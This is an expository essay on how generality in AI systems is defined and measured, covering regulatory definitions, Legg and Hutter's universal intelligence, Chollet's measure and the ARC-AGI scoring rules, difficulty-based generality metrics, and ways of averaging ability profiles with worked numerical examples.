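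Regulating by use gives evaluators a specific use to test again. If a bank screens loan applications with a language model, an auditor can test it on past loans, just as with an older system, though the bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the model. Regulating by use works less well for dangers that do not depend on an approved use, such as help with making a biological weapon. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a rule about uses comes too late. For such cases, Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept technical criteria where rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

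A clear target also guarantees less than the argument implies. The Go program KataGo had a very clear target, but people used it for years before anyone tried the ring positions that defeat it.

### Four cases

The schemes can be compared on four models. The first plays only chess and took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The second is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The third writes only code and also took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The fourth is a general language model that an insurance company has fine-tuned to sort claims.

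| Scheme | What decides | Chess | Protein structure | Code only | Fine-tuned for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Demonstrated range and level | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | General if it keeps its other abilities |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Demonstrated range | G.1 | G.1 | G.2 or G.3 | G.3 if it keeps its other abilities |
| European Commission | Computation and outputs, with range as a check | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | Presumed general-purpose | General-purpose |
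| SB 53 | Training data, design and adaptability | Not a foundation model | Not a foundation model | Unclear | Probably a foundation model |
| Wang, Selbst and colleagues | Method and purpose of training | Task-specific | Task-specific | General-purpose | General-purpose |

Some of these answers come directly from the sources. Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold as narrow, the Commission uses the chess model as an example, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues state that a general model remains general-purpose after fine-tuning for one task. The others come from applying the definitions as written, and a court or the researchers might decide differently.

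All five schemes give the same result for chess and protein structure. A rule based on computation alone would have included the chess model, so the Commission needed a second condition.

These definitions classify the code model differently because programming can be seen as one task or as thousands. Morris and colleagues treat even a general language model as a narrow system when they consider only its simple coding. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the model is at G.2 if programming is one domain, and at G.3 if writing a game and analysing medical data count as two. The model meets both of the Commission's conditions, since code is text, and its developer would have to show that writing code is a narrow set of tasks. None of the Commission's examples covers this case. Under SB 53, a lawyer could argue either way about whether a huge collection of programs is a "broad" data set.

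The disagreement over the insurer's model also arises because the two research scales rate what a system can do now, while the Commission looks at the model's history. Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that the new job does not need, and asking the model to translate a letter or explain a tax rule would show whether it has kept them. The Commission counts anything the original developer does after the main training run as part of the same model. If the insurer does the fine-tuning, it takes on a provider's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, that means more than $10^{24}$, which is far more than it takes to teach the model to sort claims.

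The insurer's staff may never see this breadth. If the insurer's software accepts only claim forms and returns only a category, the deployed system is narrow even though the model inside it is general. An auditor can then test the system on past claims, while the duties for general-purpose models stay with the company that trained the original model.

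## Generality as success in all environments, or as efficient learning of new tasks

The usual schemes for classifying AI systems let their users decide what counts as one task. Two formal definitions of intelligence try to avoid counting tasks by hand. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight given to simpler environments. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines it as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills. A system with a lot of built-in knowledge can do well by the first definition but poorly by the second.

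### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition drawn from the work of psychologists. Intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The formal version for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

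- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a set of probabilities for what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after each action.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of that length almost certainly has no short description.
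- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns a reward of 0.1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of 0.5, and one that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. $E$ also includes versions of the game with biased coins, where an agent that notices the bias and changes its guess will do better. Agents that learn therefore tend to score higher overall.

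The weights are a form of *Occam's razor*, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial exists that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter consider 10 the intelligent choice. Because they give simple environments more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

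A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The descriptions here are unrealistically short.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist in A | Specialist in C | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.031** | **0.244** |

The all-rounder scores almost eight times as much as the specialist in C, as it should. But it loses narrowly to the specialist in A, because A has more than half of the total weight. The full definition has infinitely many environments, so a specialist in one of them will usually score very little. Environments people care about, such as chess or a day's work in an office, would also have tiny weights because they take so long to describe, so an agent could fail at all of them and lose hardly any of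 its score.

### Objections to universal intelligence

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ because nobody can calculate $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces some output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. This matters less for a definition than for a test, and Legg and Hutter distinguish the two. Researchers could still estimate the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments.

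The choice of *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose language the programs are written in, is a more serious difficulty. A program's length depends on that language, and Legg and Hutter do not specify the machine. If a different machine gave C the 2-bit description and A the 5-bit one, the same specialist in C would score 0.25 and the same specialist in A only 0.031.

Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. They say this number is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of only 10 bits can change it by a factor of 1,024. Jan Leike and Hutter examined the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective, because its result depends on the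 machine. Anyone who insisted on a simple, natural machine would have to explain what makes a machine natural.

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, show that no method of learning does better on average than guessing when every possible world counts equally. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If all four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then 0000 is as likely as 0001, and every way of predicting is right half the time. The same holds for any other first three digits. Anyone who claims that one system is more general than another therefore has to assume that some tasks matter more or come up more often than others.

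Legg and Hutter's weights are such an assumption, so the theorems do not refute their measure, though the assumption may not be a good one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is easier to defend as a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data than as a rule for deciding which environments should count most towards a score.

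### Buying skill with knowledge or practice

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that even human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. He therefore rejects a single scale for all possible minds and proposes measuring AI on the range of tasks that matter to people.

His main objection to measuring skill alone is that developers can raise a system's skill on a known task as much as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Deep Blue's developers relied on built-in knowledge, while MuZero's relied on practice. Both kinds of skill count fully in Legg and Hutter's formula, because $V_\mu^\pi$ depends only on the reward an agent collects, not on where its skill came from.

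Chollet grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they or their developers have already met:

- **No generalisation:** a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible position never meets anything new.
- **Local generalisation:** the system handles new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat in a photograph it has not seen.
- **Broad generalisation:** the system handles a whole range of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee. A car that could drive itself anywhere a person can would qualify.
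- **Extreme generalisation:** the system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, as people can.

It also matters whether a task is new to the system's developers. Even if the system has never encountered a particular puzzle, they may have seen many like it and prepared the system for them. Chollet uses the term *developer-aware generalisation* for success on tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

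### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces. For example, AlphaZero's learning procedure is an intelligent system, and the network it trained to play chess is a skill program. The procedure could be somewhat intelligent in his sense, but the chess network is only a result of that intelligence.

With slightly simplified notation, his measure of a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

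$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability of that course. The fraction divides the difficulty of generalising by the system's prior knowledge and experience.

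All three parts of the fraction use lengths of programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $H(S)$ its length, and $H(S\mid X)$ the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ when it has $X$ to work from. The *priors* are

$$P = \frac{H(S)-H(S\mid M_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $M_0$ is the system before training. $P$ is the share of the solution that was already in the system. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly affects it. The *experience* is

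$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\left[H(S\mid M_t)-H(S\mid M_t,d_t)\right]$$

where $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then. Each term measures how much the new data could have told the system about the solution. If a slow learner misses something and receives it again, it counts again. If a fast learner has already absorbed it, the repeat costs nothing.

The *generalisation difficulty* is

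$$GD = \frac{H(S\mid R,M_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $R$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. $GD$ is the share of the solution that neither $R$ nor the original system supplies. Chollet gives the example of points on a line. A program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the one at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, at −0.1, is also "true", so this rule fails. A program that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. A learner that keeps only the simplest rule can be badly prepared for new cases, so Chollet is more wary of simplicity than Legg and Hutter are, although they apply Occam's razor to explanations of an environment and he is writing about programs for acting in it.

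Suppose three systems reach the same skill on one task, with $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ both set to 1 and a single possible course of training.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A test of skill alone would rate the three systems equally. The system with the solution mostly built in comes last because it had little left to work out. The slow learner gets half the fast learner's score because it used twice as much knowledge and experience in total.

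$H$ is Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate this formula either. Nobody knows the shortest program that can drive a car, or how much of that program a trained network already contains. When a language model is tested on a new game, everything it learned in earlier training counts as part of $M_0$, and there is no way to measure how much of that is relevant to the game. Chollet accepts that the values $\omega_T$ are also subjective. He does not present his definition as the only correct one, and wanted it to guide the design of tests.

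*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. An experienced doctor who learns slowly but diagnoses well would score poorly on Chollet's measure, yet most patients would still prefer that doctor. His definition is most useful for predicting how a system will cope with something new.

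### From the formula to the ARC-AGI puzzles

Since nobody can measure priors and experience directly, Chollet designed a test that tries to hold them constant. In the first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, each task has a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Having only a few examples limits experience, and because every task has a different rule, memorising earlier tasks helps less.

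To put people and machines on an equal footing, the tasks are supposed to need only *core knowledge*, the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. Chollet lists four kinds:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

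Words, arrows and pictures of cats are not allowed because people have to learn what they mean. Psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate, so the list may change.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than ARC assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test", because the comparison with people would be unfair. A language model trained on much of the internet, and possibly on millions of ARC-like puzzles, clearly has such priors. Its ARC-AGI scores are still informative, but they measure skill on unfamiliar puzzles rather than the efficiency in Chollet's formula.

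ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex, so a task takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. Methods that adapt to each task at test time brought large gains on both versions. The score was the share of tasks solved, regardless of how much a system had to learn along the way.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. People and models are told which of these actions are available and that the goal is to win, but not the rules or what winning involves. They have to experiment, and every experiment uses up an action. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

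*ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical version of Chollet's program lengths, which the developers used to check that the games differ from each other. They looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game took a 400-line program, one program of 400 lines or fewer that solved both would show that the games were too alike. The developers also made the 110 private games differ from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. None of these checks can establish what a model has seen in training.

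### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

The score for ARC-AGI-3 is called *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE. For each level $l$ that a system completes, it compares the number of actions the system took, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system also takes 10, it scores 100% for the level. If it takes 20, it scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of actions, which lowers its score for the level by at most 4 percentage points.

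The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose that a system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score is

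$$\frac{1\cdot 1+2\cdot 1+3\cdot 0.25+4\cdot 0.25+5\cdot 0}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{4.75}{15} \approx 32\%$$

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes four of the five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, even if it beats the baseline on all four. The total score is the average over all games.

In terms of Chollet's formula, RHAE roughly measures experience. It leaves out priors and generalisation difficulty, and relies on the design of the games to control them. It also leaves out thinking, so a model that takes few actions in the game can score well even if it reasons for an hour or runs calculations between moves.

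### Who sets the human baseline

When the benchmark came out, the baseline was the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time, and a level score could not exceed 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes these rules, but the foundation changed both on 14 April 2026. The baseline for each level is now the upper median among the first-time players who completed it, and the limit is 115%. *VISTA*, a paper published in October 2026, describes the new baseline.

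ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result, and a baseline set by an unusually good run penalized such bad luck heavily. Under the old limit, a person could also easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

The change makes a large difference on some levels. If ten people try a level and six complete it, in 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 and 40 actions, the baseline is 12 actions under the old rule (the second-best result) and 18 under the new one (the upper median). A system that takes 20 actions would score 36% under the old rule and 81% under the new one. On the hardest levels, which only two or three people complete, the second-best result is the baseline under both rules. The foundation found that scores rose by only about half a percentage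 point overall.

Neither rule counts the people who failed. If the four who gave up were ranked as slower than everyone else, the upper median of all ten players would be the sixth-best, who took 40 actions. A system that took 20 would then get the maximum score. A user of the forum LessWrong, momom2, accused the foundation of choosing its metric to guarantee high human scores.

The accusation has some basis, because the foundation advertises that people can solve 100% of the games but only accepted games that at least two people had completed, which makes the claim true by design. It tried out 414 candidate games and kept 135. It also excluded sessions from people who made little effort. The foundation's table for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, shows that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of these games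 finished it, but only two of the twelve who played another did.

OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. It did not publish the calculation, and a low figure would support its argument that the benchmark underrated its own model. But the estimate is plausible, because most attempts ended before the last level. In a similar dispute over the previous version, the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* put average human performance at 53% or lower.

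A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means roughly that a system completed every level as efficiently as a typical person who completed it. That is a reasonable standard for a test of learning, since the number of actions someone took before giving up is little evidence of how many a solution needs. But the standard is well above what an average person achieves, and different people may set the baseline on different levels.

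### GPT-6 Astra's action counts

ARC Prize had expected people to keep completing the games in fewer actions than AI systems, even once AI systems could complete them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports that this expectation was wrong. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These results used a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and Astra scored much lower with ARC Prize's standard harness.

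The best score at the benchmark's release, less than six months earlier, was 0.5%. Current models seem either to fail to work out how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. During play, Astra took notes on positions, rules and planned sequences of moves in a shorthand of its own.

The comparison with people has limits. The baseline is the median among those who finished a level, so the result does not show that Astra learns faster than the best players. The testers also received $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to think carefully before each move. Astra's advantage is also only in the number of actions it took. Its run at the highest setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus.

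Astra needed less experience than people did in these games, and the amount of experience needed is the part of Chollet's definition that ARC-AGI-3 measures best. It is not known how much relevant knowledge Astra already had. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, its low action counts would partly reflect that practice. Otherwise, they are strong evidence of efficient learning, but only in games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

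## Scoring breadth: averages, spread over difficulty and common factors

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence or Chollet's, so researchers who want a number for generality usually test a system on many tasks and combine the results. The method of combining them makes a large difference. On a scale where 100% stands for a well-educated adult, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57%, 24% or zero from nearly identical test results, depending on the method.

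### Success plotted against difficulty

Suppose two systems each solve half the problems on a test. One solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, while the other solves all the arithmetic problems and none of the language problems. Their averages are the same, but most people would call the first system more general.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates two properties that an average score mixes together. *Capability* is how far a system gets as tasks become harder. *Generality* is how consistently it solves the tasks below that difficulty. A system that can do only very simple tasks can therefore be highly general, as long as it can do nearly all of them.

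Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Its generality depends on where that area lies:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M-\Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

$M$ is larger when more of a system's successes come from difficult tasks. If the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, $2M$ equals $\Psi^2$, so the *spread* $S$ is zero and the generality $\Gamma$ is infinite. If it fails some easy tasks and solves harder ones instead, $M$ and $S$ increase and generality decreases.

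The three systems below have the same capability on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10 and equal numbers of arithmetic and language problems at each level.

| System | What it solves | Capability | $M$ | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | Everything up to 4, half of the problems from 4 to 6 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven | Language up to 2, arithmetic up to 8 | 5 | 17 | 3 | 0.33 |
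| Specialist | All arithmetic, no language | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |

The all-rounder's area is $4\times1 + 2\times0.5 = 5$, and its spread is $\sqrt{26-25}=1$. The specialist succeeds half the time at every difficulty, so its spread is $\sqrt{50-25}=5$. By this measure, the all-rounder is five times as general as the specialist.

To compare tests with different scales of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert generality to a scale from −1 to +1. A system whose success does not depend on difficulty, such as the specialist, scores 0. The all-rounder scores 0.98. A system that solved only the harder half of the test would score −1. (The published formula takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for every system above 0, so anyone using it has to take the root of the quantity's size and add the sign afterwards.)

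### People, macaques, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. They averaged 0.31 on the scale from −1 to +1, and about 13% scored below zero because they failed more on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

In another test, 48 people and 12 programs worked on series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on arithmetic progressions but missed simple series that followed a different pattern.

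People scored higher than macaques and six neural networks on both capability and generality in a test of recognising distorted pictures. People and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest pictures right, where guessing would get 50%. None of the networks did. But on a simple reinforcement learning test, programs with about the same capability as people were more general than people.

The measure also helped check the assumption that a rat can remember only a fixed number of smells. Researchers usually test this memory by counting how many smells a rat can remember before its first mistake. The ten rats in this experiment showed no such limit. Their success depended only slightly on how many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low.

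All these AI systems are older than current language models. The method would work for newer models too, but someone would have to decide how difficult each task is. Difficulty can be based on a feature of the task, such as the number of smells to remember, or on how many other test-takers fail it. The choice can reverse the result. If most of the other test-takers were calculators, every language problem would count as harder than every arithmetic problem. The specialist in the table would then score as perfectly general, because it would solve everything in the easier half of the test and nothing in the harder half.

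The ring positions that defeat the Go program KataGo are easy for people but hard for several Go programs. KataGo's failure therefore counts heavily against its generality if difficulty is measured by human standards, but less if it is measured by the standards of Go programs.

### An AGI score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of abilities instead of a scale of difficulty. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The list comes from *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory has three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

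Hendrycks and colleagues score a model on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and count a total of 100% as AGI. They leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skills. For each of the ten, they describe tasks adapted from tests for people, such as finding a way through a maze, repeating a rhythm or recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Anyone can give a model these tasks and grade it by hand.

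| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

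The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had become excellent at mathematics but could not store anything new from one conversation to the next, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile together with the total. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show which gaps the models of 2026 have.

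*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that fixing the list of abilities in advance stops a developer from picking the ones its model happens to be good at and then declaring success. But the same paper notes that this kind of breadth requires a system to cover many areas, not to cope with new conditions. The part of the test closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence is "adaptation", in which a model has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its answers. It is worth 1% of the total, the same as planning or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

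Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are simple, but what they favor depends on how the mind is divided into abilities, and no division is neutral.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

The tests come from research on people, and a machine may pass them in a different way. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against concluding that a system works like a person because it gives the same answers. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on the results of 160 psychological experiments to predict people's choices. On a standard decision task, language models without this training predicted people's choices about as well when given information about the task's structure. Centaur's good predictions were therefore poor evidence that it had acquired the mental processes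 behind those choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a similar problem, which they call "capability contortions". A developer can compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a huge amount of earlier text into its prompt, or for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. They argue that such methods are expensive, fail over days or weeks of work, and can make a system look more general than it is.

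Someone could reply that people also keep notes and look things up. Whether such aids should count depends on whether the score is meant for the deployed system or the trained model alone, as it does when a language model calls a chess engine.

### How the average changes the ranking

An arithmetic mean lets high scores in some areas make up for low scores in others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage. They think such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

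Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. It uses the *generalised mean*, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores for each ability. With $p=1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the *geometric mean*, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p=-1$ it is the *harmonic mean*. The lower $p$ is, the more the weakest scores count, and when $p$ is extremely low, only the weakest score matters.

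| Profile over ten abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% on nine, 10% on one | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 70% on all ten | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first two profiles are almost the same, but their geometric means are 79 points apart. The even profile ranks last by the arithmetic mean, second by the geometric mean and first by the harmonic mean.

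Such reversals also happen with real models. Fourati reproduces the results of four models on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro. The arithmetic mean is 58.2% for GPT-5.1 and 56.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude leads on the geometric mean, by 42.3% to 39.7%. A single benchmark, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, causes this reversal. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude 36.2%, and without it GPT-5.1 would lead on both averages.

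Instead of choosing one value of $p$, Fourati averages over all values from −1 to 1:

$$A_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} A_p\,dp$$

This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the figure in the table of ten abilities.) GPT-5 was still well ahead of GPT-4 on this measure, but much further from the human standard than on the arithmetic mean.

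### Problems with stricter averages

The argument for a stricter average is that abilities depend on each other. Fourati points to evidence that weak working memory holds back people's reasoning, and compares intelligence to an engineered system limited by its weakest part. This is convincing for memory in a system carrying out a month-long project, but much less so for musical rhythm in a system that reviews contracts. A deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of zero, yet that person's intelligence is obviously general.

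Zeros also cause a technical problem, because the geometric mean is zero whenever a single score is, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score. GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on this choice. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise it to about 39%, though users would be unlikely to notice the difference between a model that scores 0% and one that scores 1%. The combined measure would rise from 24% to about 36%.

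Even with a stricter average, the score depends on what counts as one ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If the AGI definition, which McGrew co-authored, had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for long-term memory, the average of 0% and 40%. With the same answers to the same questions, its geometric mean would then be 54% over nine abilities, instead of zero over ten.

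Dividing abilities more finely can also lower a score. Fourati calculated the geometric mean of the smaller skills inside each ability, and GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60% to almost nothing because the model got no credit for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing individual speech sounds. People as well as machines will score zero on some skill if abilities are divided finely enough.

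Fourati offers one piece of outside evidence for the combined measure. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% on the combined measure than to 58%. This is weak support, since a different benchmark would have matched a different average. In the table of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's results range from 1% on a set of very hard competition problems to 94% on an easier mathematics contest. A zero in a profile is useful to know about, but readers can already see it in the profile itself.

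### One factor or several

A different approach is to find out from the data which abilities belong together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a general factor, $g$, was partly responsible. *Factor analysis* is a method of looking for such hidden factors. In the simplest version, with a single factor, it describes the score of person $j$ on test $i$, measured from the average for that test, as

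$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i\,g_j + e_{ij}$$

where $g_j$ is the person's level on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. If one factor leaves large, related errors on several tests, researchers add another.

The same method works on a table of language models and benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI capabilities correlate highly with pre-training compute. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether such connections indicate artificial general intelligence or only achievement. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) looked for several hidden capabilities arranged in a hierarchy, a structure closer to the one psychologists use for people.

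A strong common factor does not show that any of the models is general. Factor analysis explains *differences* between test-takers, so it can't show that they all lack an ability. If three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on mathematics, and 10%, 30% and 50% on writing, but all score zero on long-term memory, one factor perfectly explains all the differences between them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory, so a factor analysis of those two models would have reflected large improvements in several abilities but not their shared lack of memory.

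The common factor can also arise because newer models usually have more training computation, more data and more work by their developers, which together raise their scores on most benchmarks. If a company separately improved a model's skill in algebra, programming and tax law every year, scores in all three would rise together and appear as a single factor, even if learning one didn't help with the others.

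Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman in 1916. He argued that tests can correlate without any general ability if each draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. With 100 independent small abilities of equal importance, two tests that each use a random 60 will share about 36. Their scores will correlate at about 0.6, although no ability is used in every test.

A factor also depends on which people or systems are tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that adding several copies of an extreme specialist, which is easy with AI, can make the other systems look like the unusual ones. In their maze experiment, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation between people, but some of those people were very general by the measure based on difficulty. Because the strength of a factor describes a group, a researcher has to look at an individual's own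 results to learn how general that individual is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

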